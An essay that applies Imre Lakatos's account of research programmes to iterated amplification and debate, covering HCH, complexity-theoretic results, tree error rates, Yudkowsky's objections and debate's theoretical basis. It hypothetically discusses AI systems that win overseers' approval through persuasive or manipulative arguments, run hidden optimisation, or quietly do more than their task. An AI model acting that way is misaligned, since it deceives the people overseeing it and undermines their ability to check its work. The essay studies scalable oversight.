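# The factored cognition hypothesis as the hard core of amplification and debate research

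## The two proposals and the idea of a hard core

Iterated amplification and debate are methods for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Paul Christiano developed amplification from 2016. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, when all three worked at OpenAI. Researchers usually discuss the two methods together because both address this problem and both depend on breaking a hard question into pieces small enough for a person to judge.

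Developers commonly train language models by asking people to compare a model's answers, then adjusting the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. This works while people can tell good answers from bad ones. But if the question is whether fifty thousand lines of code contain a security flaw, a person with an hour can judge little beyond whether the answer reads well. Training on such ratings rewards convincing answers, so a model may become very good at convincing people without becoming any better at finding flaws. Researchers call supervising a system on questions like this "scalable oversight".

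### Amplification, debate and equilibrium

In iterated amplification, a person works on a hard question with several copies of the current model as helpers. She splits the question into smaller ones, gives each to a copy, and combines their answers into one. Developers then train a new model to imitate the person and her helpers by producing that answer directly. Copies of the new model become the helpers in the next round. If all goes well, after many rounds the model should give the answers that an enormous tree of cooperating people would give, with each person handling one small piece. Christiano calls this idealised tree HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH".

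In debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who is weaker than either. They take turns, the judge names a winner, and training rewards the winning side. The judge does not need to understand the whole subject. When one debater makes a false claim, the other can challenge its weak point, and the first must defend it with narrower claims until the dispute is over something the judge can check directly. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend under this questioning than the truth.

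Whether the hope is reasonable depends on how the debaters argue once training has made them good at it, and here the theory of debate borrows a concept from game theory. A strategy is a complete plan, which fixes a player's move in every situation that can arise. Two strategies form an equilibrium if neither player can do better by switching while the other stays put. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, write u(a, b) for the first player's payoff when she plays a and her opponent plays b. The pair (a*, b*) is an equilibrium if, for every alternative a and b,

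u(a, b*) ≤ u(a*, b*) ≤ u(a*, b).

The left-hand inequality means that the first player gains nothing by switching away from a*, and the right-hand one means that her opponent gains nothing by switching away from b*. In rock-paper-scissors, both players are at equilibrium when they choose at random with equal chances, since an opponent can exploit any other strategy.

In debate, the judge's verdict determines the payoff. If training works, models that argue against each other will move towards an equilibrium of the debate game, so the designers should expect whatever behaviour is optimal there. Nothing in the game's definition favours honesty. For example, if the judge always prefers the longer speech, the equilibrium is two very long speeches.

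### Lakatos on refutation

Work on the two methods has continued for about ten years despite several unfavorable results. In response, researchers changed definitions, protocols and theorems but kept other claims. The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) built an account of science around this pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) traces his account to his dissatisfaction with Karl Popper, who held that scientists should reject a theory once it has led to a false prediction. Scientists often keep such theories, and Lakatos thought they were often right to.

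His argument starts from logic. A general theory seldom predicts anything by itself. An astronomer cannot work out what she will see tonight from Newton's three laws and his law of gravitation alone; she also needs the masses, positions and speeds of the bodies concerned, and some theory of how her telescope works. Together, the laws (H) and everything else she needs (A) imply an observation (O). If O fails to appear, H and A cannot both be true, but logic does not determine which to reject, so somebody has to decide.

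*Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) gives the orbit of Uranus as the textbook case. In the early nineteenth century the planet strayed from its calculated path. Astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where that planet had to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to the spot.

In Lakatos's vocabulary, the hard core of a research programme is the set of theses that its members decide not to treat as refuted, such as Newton's laws. They instead change the auxiliary assumptions in the protective belt, such as the number of planets. The rule against blaming the core is the programme's negative heuristic. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos shows how long people can keep following this rule, using an imaginary planet that strays from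 its predicted orbit. A Newtonian suggests that an unknown body is disturbing the orbit. If no telescope finds the body, he proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it and sends up a satellite to look for the cloud. If the satellite records no cloud, he blames the theory behind its instruments. He never doubts the law of gravitation. Lakatos did not regard this as cheating, because each excuse gave astronomers something new to look for.

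The belt can also include assumptions that nobody has written down. William Prout claimed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chlorine's was measured at 35.5, and Prout's followers blamed impure samples and spent decades improving purification methods. According to Lakatos in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, the faulty assumption was that chemical methods can always separate two pure elements. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes that react alike, and only physical methods can separate them.

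Programmes also have a positive heuristic, a partly worked-out set of hints on how to improve the protective belt. Newton began with a single point-like planet going round a fixed point-like sun. He then had both revolve about their common centre of gravity, added more planets, gave them size and spin, and only then included the gravitational pull between planets. He made most of these changes to solve theoretical problems, with little help from observation, and he knew at the time that each model was false. Theorists of amplification and debate also begin with models they know to be false, such as a judge who never errs on a small question. Pointing out that such a model is false is no objection if the programme includes a plan for replacing it.

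### Better and worse ways of saving a theory

If researchers could protect the core without limit, they could defend any dogma. Lakatos set a limit by judging a programme on its record over time. A programme is progressive if its revisions lead to predictions of new facts and some of those predictions are confirmed. Otherwise it is degenerating. Lakatos required every revision to add predictions but required only occasional confirmation, which allows for long periods of apparent failure. He also accepted that researchers may have to abandon the core once the programme no longer yields predictions of new facts.

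Lakatos distinguished three kinds of ad hoc revision. The first predicts nothing that the old version did not. The second predicts new facts, but all the predictions fail. The third is harder to catch because it makes new predictions and some come true, but it has no connection with the programme's guiding idea, so the series of revisions amounts to patching. Lakatos thought that much of the social psychology of his day was like this. *Hypothesis That Saves the Day. Ad Hoc Reasoning in Pseudoscience* records a similar standard among Popper's successors, for whom a change to an auxiliary assumption is legitimate if researchers can test it independently and it does not reduce the theory's empirical content.

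Lakatos had a different account of mathematics, which he worked out earlier in "Proofs and Refutations", a dialogue between a teacher and his students about Euler's formula for polyhedra. The formula, V − E + F = 2, relates the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher presents a proof, due to Cauchy, which begins by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat. A student then produces a picture frame, a solid with a hole through the middle. It has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. Its surface also can't be stretched flat after a face is removed, so it is a counterexample to a step of the proof as well as to the formula.

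One response is to make the refuted step a condition of the theorem, so that the formula is claimed only for polyhedra without holes or tunnels. Lakatos called this lemma incorporation. It shows what the proof relied on and rules out the picture frame as a counterexample, but the theorem now covers fewer solids. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the restriction excludes some solids that have a hole and still obey the formula. For example, a cube with a square tunnel, whose two pierced faces are rings, has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces, and 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. Taken to its extreme, the method leaves only the empty statement that the formula holds for all the polyhedra for which it holds.

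Some counterexamples refute a theorem's conclusion without contradicting any of its stated premises. They show that the proof relies on a hidden lemma, which someone has to identify before it can become an explicit condition. No proof can then settle how many of the cases people care about satisfy that condition. A theorem about debate that holds only for certain kinds of questions may be correct and still not help with supervising a real model.

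### Three candidates and three tests

Three claims could plausibly be the hard core of the work on amplification and debate. The first, the factored cognition hypothesis, is that people can correctly answer the questions that matter by splitting the thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks, each done with little context. The second is that HCH, the tree of copies of one person, is aligned, meaning that its answers would serve that person's aims. This claim can be about the weak form of HCH, where copies only pass questions down and answers up, or the strong form, where they can also exchange messages and use a shared external memory. The third, the honest-equilibrium claim, is that when both debaters play their best strategies, both argue honestly and the correct answer wins.

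If a question cannot be answered through small tasks with little context, the weak tree will get it wrong however well-meaning the person at its nodes, and a debate about it may never reach anything the judge can check. This is some reason to regard the factored cognition hypothesis as the hard core, but it is not enough, because a claim can be logically basic to a body of work without anyone protecting it from refutation.

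None of the researchers described their work in Lakatos's terms, so identifying a hard core means inferring from their conduct which claim they decided to protect. Three tests seem reasonable. A core claim should appear in every version of the programme, the researchers should blame something else when something fails, and the work should lose its point if the claim is false.

The Newtonian case shows how these tests work. The law of gravitation is in all of Newton's models, starting with the one that treats a planet as a point. When Uranus did not move as predicted, astronomers blamed an unseen body rather than the law. Without the law, they would have had nothing to calculate. By contrast, the idea that planets are roughly spherical spinning tops, which Lakatos offered as a summary of Newton's positive heuristic, fails the test of constancy. The early models don't include it, and later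 ones have bulging planets.

No single test is enough. All work on debate assumes that judges can read, for example, but nobody would call that assumption a hard core. The test of blame is the most informative, but it applies only when something has gone wrong and the researchers recorded how they interpreted it. The test of pointlessness requires guessing what people would have done in other circumstances, and it is the easiest to bias towards an answer one already favours. A hard core can be testable. *Popper, Kuhn, Lakatos and Aim-Oriented Empiricism* (2012) describes it as a testable theory that scientists have decided to treat as beyond refutation, so somebody could run an experiment on a core claim, get a poor result, and keep the claim.

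Protecting a core is not a fault. Lakatos asked only that the members of a programme report its results honestly and admit when its predictions fail or it stops producing new ones. Some ways of protecting a claim make that impossible. Researchers quietly shield a claim (the term is not Lakatos's) when they keep relying on it but no longer state it as something a result could overturn. They narrow a claim openly when they say it was too broad, name the cases they are giving up, and defend the rest. The mathematician who restricts Euler's formula to solids without tunnels narrows it openly, since anyone can see what the new theorem leaves out. He would have been shielding it if he had stopped mentioning the proof's assumptions and kept using the formula for solids he never examined.

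In practice, the difference shows up across documents of different dates. An early paper states what outcome would count against the claim, a later one depends on the claim just as much, and nothing written since the early paper states what would count against it now. Silence alone proves little, because the researchers may have dropped the claim, or one of them may have stated the conditions in a little-read blog post. Lemma incorporation can fall on either side. A theorem with a stated decomposability condition makes its assumption explicit, but a research plan that cites the theorem and takes for granted that real questions meet the condition shields the claim in the application instead of the proof.

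### Where the scheme fits badly

Lakatos wrote about theories of nature. Amplification and debate are proposals for building something, but they also have consequences that could turn out false. If the honest-equilibrium claim is roughly right for trained models and human judges, then judges who lack the relevant knowledge should reach the correct answer more often after hearing two opposed debaters than after hearing one adviser, and this advantage should hold up as the debaters become more skilled. Someone who thinks that debate mainly rewards rhetoric expects the reverse. A result that the two sides predict differently in advance is as good a novel prediction as an engineering programme can offer. Good performance by a debate-trained model is weaker evidence, because a larger model might have performed well under any method, and because a device can work even if the theory behind it is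 wrong. Sadi Carnot, for example, found the limit on the efficiency of heat engines in 1824 while wrongly treating heat as a fluid.

Facts already known can count too, under an amendment by Elie Zahar that Lakatos accepted. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein, but it still counts in favour of general relativity because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he devised the theory to solve other problems. By the same reasoning, a debate protocol gets little credit for handling the failure its designers built it to handle, and more for handling one they had not considered.

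Much of the work consists of theorems, which predict no observations. Lakatos faced the same difficulty when he assessed Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of confirmation. Carnap set out to show how evidence partly supports scientific theories, but after years of solving sub-problems, and sub-problems of those, he was writing about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos judged this a degenerating shift because Carnap's programme had generated the new problems itself and they were less interesting than the original one. A theorem about debate can be assessed in the same way, by asking whether it brings researchers closer to supervising a model on questions that people cannot judge, or repairs a difficulty that exists only inside an earlier theorem.

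Verdicts of this sort are sometimes wrong, and they are especially likely to be wrong about a programme only ten years old. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that the attempt to explain group differences in measured intelligence by environment was a degenerating programme. In 1987 James Flynn reported large gains in test scores between generations of the same populations. Heredity could not explain these gains, and the environmental programme took the lead. Lakatos held that his criteria could be used to appraise a programme's record, but not to tell anyone to stop working on it.

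A more basic worry is that there may be no hard core. Lakatos contrasted mature science, which consists of research programmes, with immature science, which proceeds by patched-up trial and error. He was also willing to treat all of science as one vast programme, held together by the rule that new conjectures should have more empirical content than their predecessors. *Popper, Kuhn, Lakatos and Aim-Oriented Empiricism* notes that, for Lakatos, this programme has no core. The same could be true, on a smaller scale, of amplification and debate research. The people who work on it may share a problem and a preference for certain tools, but be ready to give up any particular thesis about them. If so, the record should show that each of the three candidates was abandoned at some point by people who continued the research. Lakatos also remarked that a core takes shape slowly, by trial and error,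 so its absence from the earliest papers would not prove that there is none.

Describing research this way also risks inventing a tidier history than the one that happened. Lakatos recommended telling the rational version first and then comparing it with the facts, and his own accounts did not always match them. He wrote that Prout knew of many anomalies and explained them away, then added a footnote: "Alas, all this is rational reconstruction rather than actual history." Prout had in fact denied that there were any anomalies. Attributing to researchers only what they wrote at the time guards against this mistake.

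No one appears to have published a Lakatosian account of amplification or debate. The nearest precedent, from a neighbouring field, is *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022), which applies Lakatos's framework to the use of artificial neural networks as models of the brain. It describes core principles that researchers in the programme do not usually challenge and a belt of hypotheses that they test by experiment. The task is easier there in one respect, because the paper sets out the core of only one programme.

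Amplification and debate may be two separate research programmes. They share an author, Christiano, and much of their vocabulary, but this doesn't establish that they share a hard core, and the two methods make different demands on a question. Amplification has to assemble a complete answer, so it depends on every branch of the tree of subquestions. A debate follows a single line of dispute from the original question down to one checkable claim, and leaves the other branches unexplored. Debate might therefore work on a question that amplification can't answer. If so, a result could refute amplification without refuting debate, and anyone claiming that the two share a core must first apply the three tests to each method separately.

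## 2016 to 2018: humans consulting HCH and the claim that it is aligned

On 29 January 2016 Christiano posted a short definition of the idealised tree, which he republished as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). Suppose that a man called Hugh has a machine that answers questions. The machine replies to each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to consult. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult a further copy, and so on without end. If H(Q, M) stands for the answer Hugh gives to question Q when he can consult a machine M, then HCH is a machine for which

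HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH)

for every question Q.

HCH appears on both sides of this equation, which is a problem unless every chain of questions ends. If Hugh passes each question on unchanged, any answer satisfies the equation. A reader, cousin_it, raised the worse possibility of a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Christiano agreed that the definition allows a whole class of solutions unless the queries are well-founded, and that ruling out the bad ones would take work.

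Limiting the depth of the tree removes this difficulty, because the people at the bottom must answer without a machine. If each person asks ten sub-questions and there are three levels below the top, the tree needs 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 copies of Hugh. The Hugh at the top reads only ten answers, although the other 1,110 copies worked on them.

Christiano offered HCH as the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", roughly what a person would conclude after thinking for as long as the question deserved. If HCH defines what Hugh would conclude on reflection, then its answers match his reflective judgment by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. The claim that HCH is aligned therefore has content only if there is a separate standard for judging its answers, such as whether they serve Hugh's aims.

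### How training approximates the tree

Nobody can assemble 1,111 copies of a person, let alone an unlimited number. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes how to train a model towards the same result. The model, X, learns to predict the answers of a team, Amplify^H(X), made up of a human expert, H, and several copies of X. A second model learns to imitate H's part in the team, so the developers don't have to consult a person every time.

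At first, X answers at random, so H gets no useful help. But H can answer some questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into pieces that X can handle, and X learns to copy the resulting answers.

If the copying were perfect, the stages would match the tree exactly. After one round, X imitates a person working alone. In the second, H consults ten copies of that model, so X learns to imitate 11 people. The third round gives 111 and the fourth 1,111. The developers run only one level of the tree in each round, but the team X imitates grows about tenfold each time.

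The trained model does not contain the tree, and it may find shortcuts that no person in the tree would use. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, since treating a problem as a whole is often more efficient than solving its parts separately. But a good tree does not guarantee a good model, because the two can agree on every training question and disagree elsewhere. The researchers tested the method on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a short program in place of the person. The model learned almost as fast as it did when trained on correct answers. They wrote that this gave no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

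### The argument by induction

The argument that the trained model is safe has the form of a proof by induction over a series of successive models. The base case is that the first model, A₀, is aligned because it is too weak to cause much trouble. The inductive step has two premises. The first is that if any model Aₙ in the series is aligned, so is a team made up of a person and several copies of Aₙ. The second is that if the team is aligned, so is Aₙ₊₁, the model that developers train from it. Together, the base case and the two premises imply that every model in the series is aligned, however capable the later ones become.

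In *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, Alex Zhu gives reasons for believing the premises. For the training premise, Zhu argues that the new model is stronger than the old one but weaker than the team that trains it, so the team can occasionally examine the new model's reasoning in depth and punish anything subversive. Copying alone would not be enough, because small losses would build up over a hundred rounds.

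The premise about teams has obvious counterexamples. Zhu imagines someone who wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of helpers decides that more views would help, and another group, which knows nothing about revenue, raises views by counting each one three times. Every helper is trying to do as asked. Zhu calls it an open question how to make a team more capable without losing alignment in this way.

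Christiano responded by changing the property that the induction preserves to what he called corrigibility, because a chain of well-meaning delegates a hundred layers deep may end up with a badly distorted idea of what the person at the top wanted. Zhu describes corrigibility as being aligned and also extremely cautious about whether one is aligned and cautious enough. A corrigible helper asks when it is unsure. Christiano's intuition was that corrigibility is simple enough to teach, and that a somewhat corrigible system will try to become more so. If that is right, corrigibility should grow stronger with each round. Zhu reported that Christiano would be far more pessimistic about the whole approach if this intuition were wrong.

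In Lakatos's terms, this revises the protective belt. Christiano replaced the property but kept the inductive structure, and with it the assumption that people and their helpers can do hard work by dividing it up.

HCH is useful here because it removes the training premise. Its copies are perfect, so any remaining doubt about HCH concerns teams.

### Whether the tree is capable enough

In the 2016 post, Christiano considered versions of HCH that someone could build, such as one that replaces the perfect imitation with a real prediction algorithm. He hoped that such a system would be as capable as the algorithm inside it and, separately, that it would stay aligned with the person's enlightened judgement. He did not claim to know that either was true, and he saw a tension between them. If Hugh refuses to act on answers he can't follow, he protects his interests but gets less done.

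The argument that HCH is capable enough rests on the idea of universality. According to Zhu, Christiano thought that a reasoner above some threshold can reach any conclusion if it reflects for long enough, and that most people are above the threshold while chimpanzees are not. Zhu illustrates this with Fermat's last theorem. Suppose that someone with an IQ of 180 who knows only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ makes progress a hundred times slower. Then someone with an IQ of 120 could prove it in 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion years.

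The ratios are guesses, but the amount of thinking is not the problem. cousin_it asked what a tree with ten levels in total could do if each person had a day to think and could ask ten sub-questions. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion copies, who together do roughly three million years of work. Three more levels would make it three billion years. Christiano guessed that the ten-level tree could start without calculus and reach general relativity, provided the copies could also pass around references to stored text, but he added that most people were less optimistic.

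Zhu's argument concerns one person who thinks for two billion years and remembers what he has learned, but each copy in the tree has only a day and starts afresh. The argument applies to the tree only if a copy can pass on everything that matters about a half-finished line of thought in a message that the next copy can absorb and still have time to extend. Universality does not establish this condition, which is a version of the factored cognition hypothesis.

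### Weak HCH, strong HCH and what they can compute

The 2016 definition describes weak HCH, which lacks the direct messages and shared memory of the strong form. According to Zhu, by 2018 Christiano meant the strong form when he wrote "HCH", but most readers still thought he meant the weak form.

Shared memory helps most with accumulated knowledge. Suppose Hugh has never learned calculus and someone asks the tree to design a rocket. In weak HCH, copies can share what they discover only through questions and answers. In strong HCH, they can build a library on calculus, and later copies can look up the page they need.

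Evan Hubinger made the difference precise using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length n, such as n² or n³. PSPACE applies the same limit to memory instead, so the time may be much longer. EXP allows exponentially many steps, such as 2ⁿ. R contains every problem a computer can solve in finite time, however long.

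In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger (2020) assumes that the person can solve anything in P and nothing harder, and that training produces an optimal model. A training method "accesses" a class if, for every problem in it, the person has a quick strategy under which any optimal model gives the right answer. He first showed that weak HCH accesses PSPACE. In his proof, each person receives a complete description of a computer's memory, carries out one step of its program and passes the updated description to the next person, which works as long as the description is short enough to read.

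Exponentially long computations may fill more memory than anyone can read. In *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), Hubinger avoided this problem by having nobody pass the memory on. One copy works out what state the computer was in after step i, and another works out which symbol stood at a given place at that time, each by asking a few questions about step i − 1. The step numbers may be enormous, but they are short to write down. For example, 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits.

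For strong HCH, Hubinger lets messages contain pointers, which are references to text stored elsewhere. Each person changes one small piece of the memory and passes on a pointer to the rest, so the memory's total size no longer matters. Strong HCH therefore accesses R. All these results are lower bounds, so they leave open whether each form can do more.

People dispute how much these proofs apply to real systems. One commenter on Hubinger's earlier post argued that no physical machine can solve problems outside P, so nobody will ever build the optimal models that the proofs describe. The commenter concluded that safety arguments that assume such models don't apply to the ones people will build. Another replied that complexity classes are only an analogy. He said he could solve a small instance of a problem that is hard in general, but could not multiply a trillion numbers, even though that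 problem is in P. He still thought the proofs were worth having, because a learning algorithm deserves more trust if someone has proved that it works under ideal conditions.

### What the extra capability costs

In all of Hubinger's constructions, the person follows a table of rules. She reads a state and a symbol, looks up the next state, and writes it down. The tree's power in these proofs therefore doesn't depend on her judgement. She doesn't need to know what the computation is for, and she would behave the same way if it were designing a weapon.

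Zhu saw the same problem in the rocket example. He thought strong HCH could probably manage it, but the people would be acting as workers for a higher-level system, like ants in a colony. His list of open problems includes whether people can safely decompose every task that matters without in effect building an aligned AI out of "human transistors".

Moving from weak to strong HCH therefore answered the capability objection but partly weakened the alignment claim. Shared memory lets the tree use knowledge that no one in it has. But the tree was expected to serve Hugh's aims because someone who shares them handled every piece of the work, and his good intentions can only affect what he understands.

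Weak HCH isn't safe from this either. Hubinger's proof for EXP has people act as transistors without using any shared memory, so the danger comes from how the copies use the tree, and the permitted channels only make that use easier or harder. Anyone who claims that HCH is aligned must therefore mean HCH used in a certain way. In a comment under the 2018 exchange with Yudkowsky described below, Christiano called a decomposition "fair" if the people in it were not acting as human transistors. He named the restriction without defining it. Adding it to the claim as an explicit condition would be lemma incorporation.

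### When one copy goes wrong

Even if everyone understands their own task, a large team has many chances to make a mistake. Suppose that each of the 1,111 copies errs with probability 0.1%, independently of the others, and that a single error spoils the final answer. The tree then succeeds with probability 0.999¹¹¹¹, or about 0.33, so it fails about 67% of the time. For the tree to fail only 1% of the time under the same assumptions, each copy could err at most once in about 110,000 tasks.

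The error rate is invented, and the estimated chance of failure comes mostly from the assumption that one error is enough to cause failure. A person who receives ten answers may notice that one is absurd. If each person on the way up the tree catches a bad answer with some fixed probability, the chance of failure falls greatly.

| Share of bad answers caught at each level | Failure with 1,111 copies | Failure with ten levels (1.1 billion copies) |
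|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | Almost certain |
| 80% | 1.5% | 51% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Each level down has ten times as many copies who could make a mistake, so errors from deep in the tree stay under control only if each check catches more than 90% of them. Above that threshold, making the tree deeper does little harm, but below it, a deep enough tree will fail however careful the individual copies are.

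The tree's failure rate also depends on whether the copies err independently. If three copies answer every question from the same sub-answers, their errors are independent, and the majority decides, the chance of a wrong verdict on any one question drops to about three in a million, and the whole tree fails about 0.3% of the time. Christiano's reliability amplification is based on this idea. But the voters are all copies of Hugh and share his blind spots. If all three copies make a tenth of his errors together, the tree fails about 11% of the time, and adding more voters hardly helps. At the other extreme, if all 1,111 copies erred on exactly the same occasions, the tree would fail only 0.1% of the time.

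Most such failures would be wrong answers. A slip in arithmetic makes the tree less capable without making it pursue someone else's aims. The calculation counts against alignment only if a lapse in one copy can take over the final answer, for example by producing an argument so persuasive that each reader passes it up. Christiano acknowledged this risk, describing it as "memetic" selection among the ideas that spread through the tree. Such selection undermines the fixed catch rates in the table, because the arguments that reach the top are the ones that people are worst at catching. He used the term "security amplification" for reducing the number of inputs that could set off such a failure. Voting does little against these arguments, since one that fools one Hugh will probably fool the other two.

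### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had suggested the recursive acronym HCH, wrote the most detailed early criticism. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018) presents his objections with Christiano's replies inserted between them. Yudkowsky warned that he might have misunderstood the proposal.

Yudkowsky began with the premise about teams. Christiano had described to him a mass of people who each live for a day and pass messages around, none of whom understands the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who produces Chinese sentences by following rules but understands none of them. The room as a whole may know Chinese, but the man inside can't use it to order the food he likes. Similarly, Yudkowsky argued, good people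 who operate parts of a machine they don't understand cannot make the machine good.

Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system is aligned because its parts are. In his view, misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, meaning processes that search hard for something other than what the person wants. He hoped to start with weak agents free of such processes, combine them without introducing any, and repeat.

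Yudkowsky then turned to capability. He asked how agents who start with arithmetic and live for one day, long enough to get as far as algebra, could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on second derivatives. He chose this example because no everyday metaphor explains the method well enough for someone to use it. He expected such agents to succeed only by blindly running some larger intelligence. Christiano thought that people with only a short time each would still eventually converge on good enough answers, and he proposed to settle the question by experiment.

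Yudkowsky then combined the two objections, arguing that a large enough collection of agents might search for whatever wins their approval and might find ways of manipulating them. Christiano agreed that aligned agents can implement unaligned optimisation, and that amplification works only if people can add capability without doing so. He wrote, "I think this is a disagreement about the decomposability of cognitive work."

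By this point in the exchange, Christiano's claim that HCH is aligned depended on the factored cognition hypothesis. He had conceded that aligned parts do not automatically make an aligned whole. His case now rested on the expectation that people can divide hard thinking into pieces they understand, so that they never need to run a powerful search they can't inspect. If that is false, the tree is either too weak to be useful or strong in a way that gives no reason to trust it.

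Yudkowsky's remaining objections concerned training. He thought the best idea in the proposal was that an exact imitation of a good person has only that person's properties. Ordinary training can check that a program solves a Rubik's cube, but not that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending out mobile phone signals. Exact imitation would avoid this problem, but inexact imitation might not. Christiano agreed, and said he had never expected exact imitation to be feasible. He planned to rely on a smarter overseer with access to the model's reasoning, and on methods for finding the situations in which a model behaves worst. He said that if someone convinced him either was impossible, he would be "largely convinced" that he was doomed.

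Yudkowsky also argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outdoing them. For example, it is easier to build a program that beats a great Go player than one whose moves a scholar could not distinguish from that player's. He concluded that an AI able to imitate people perfectly would already be a dangerous superintelligence, and that developers would need to have made it safe beforehand. Christiano was willing to accept imitations that "mess up all over the place", as long as their mistakes made them less competent rather than hostile.

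The last objection was about the amount of human data required. Christiano had earlier suggested training a million predictors and discarding those whose predictions proved wrong, and Yudkowsky estimated that this would take at least 14 million samples of a person thinking for a day. Christiano thought better mathematics could reduce that number, but he had already become pessimistic about the idea and now preferred other techniques.

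Christiano had given up the ensemble of predictors, and he readily denied that his case needed exact imitation or a general rule that aligned parts make an aligned whole, but he kept the assumption that hard thinking can be divided. This fits the pattern of a hard core, though at this stage he named the assumption as the point in dispute and asked for a test instead of protecting it from criticism.

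In the comments, Christiano also discussed what could make it false. One reader doubted that knowledge can build up unless individuals have time to absorb it. The reader accepted that the approach could work with scientists who each think for a week, but expected ten million scientists with ten minutes each to do worse than one with a week, unless they acted like transistors in a computer. Christiano answered that a group can spread a theory across many people, with one person responsible for each part. He claimed that this works for anything people can formalise, because intuition only gets them faster to conclusions they could also reach through formal steps.

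Christiano accepted one limit, which he credited to Wei Dai, another regular critic. Hugh may have a skill, such as translating between two languages, that is stored only in the connections of his brain and that he can use only when he takes in the whole sentence. No set of small questions can extract such a skill. Christiano replied that the tree didn't need to inherit these skills as long as it could relearn them from data. His reply openly narrows the claim from reproducing whatever a person can do to eventually finding equally good ways of handling evidence.

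Later in the same thread, he wrote that he thought there was a good chance that people could learn to break a task like inventing Hessian-free optimisation into tiny pieces. If they could, he expected good demonstrations within a year or two. Two years later, a reader pointed out that none seemed to have appeared. He replied that there was reasonable progress on easier questions, though much slower than he had hoped, and that he had changed his mind mostly "about people, institutions, and getting things done".

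## 2018: debate and the claim that honesty is an equilibrium

Debate grew out of Geoffrey Irving's worry that asking people to break questions down would be so inefficient that amplification would lose out to unsafe methods. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), he recalled imagining one model that answers questions, a second that explains the answers, a third that explains the explanations, and so on, and finding the idea ridiculous. He changed his mind because of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. If the second model looks for flaws in the answer and the third looks for flaws in those objections, the process becomes a two-player game, and AlphaGo had shown how well machine learning could play such games.

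In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two debaters each state an answer, and the answers may be the same. They then make a limited number of short statements, and the judge is instructed, for example, to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. After training, developers can skip the debate and use a debater's opening answer, since training has rewarded the debater for answers it can defend.

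"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The judge might feel sure after any of these statements, and she would be wrong after some of them. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali beats Alaska. A debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points to win, which keeps the debate on a single line of argument.

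Irving and colleagues based the proposal on one conjecture: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They wrote that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. They hoped that, if it does, both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could at every equilibrium, which is the honest-equilibrium claim. They also hoped that training could get close to an equilibrium and produce debaters about as capable as models trained without safety measures.

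### What a weak judge can decide

To find out how far debate could extend a judge's reach, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time. On its own, H can solve only problems in P. If Alice can show it a statement x, H can settle any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check once somebody has found them. A large sudoku may take ages to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid. For a question q, the answer is yes if

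∃x H(q, x) = 1,

meaning that there is some x that H accepts. If Bob may reply with a statement y, the answer is yes only if Alice has a statement that survives every reply:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

Problems of this form make up the class Σ₂P, and each further turn moves debate one class up the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with limited memory but unlimited time. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer.

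The proof treats the debate as a game tree. Each leaf is a complete debate, which H marks as a win for Alice or for Bob. Working up from the leaves, a position is marked as winning for Alice if it is her move and at least one move leads to a position that is winning for her, or if it is Bob's move and all of his moves do. The mark at the top shows who wins if both play their best. By a standard result, every problem in PSPACE can be written as such a tree, with the top marked for Alice exactly when the answer is yes.

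Two debaters can check a very long computation by repeatedly halving the part they dispute. Suppose they disagree about the result of a program that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Alice states what the computer's memory contains halfway through, and Bob says which half contains the error. They repeat this on that half, and after 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

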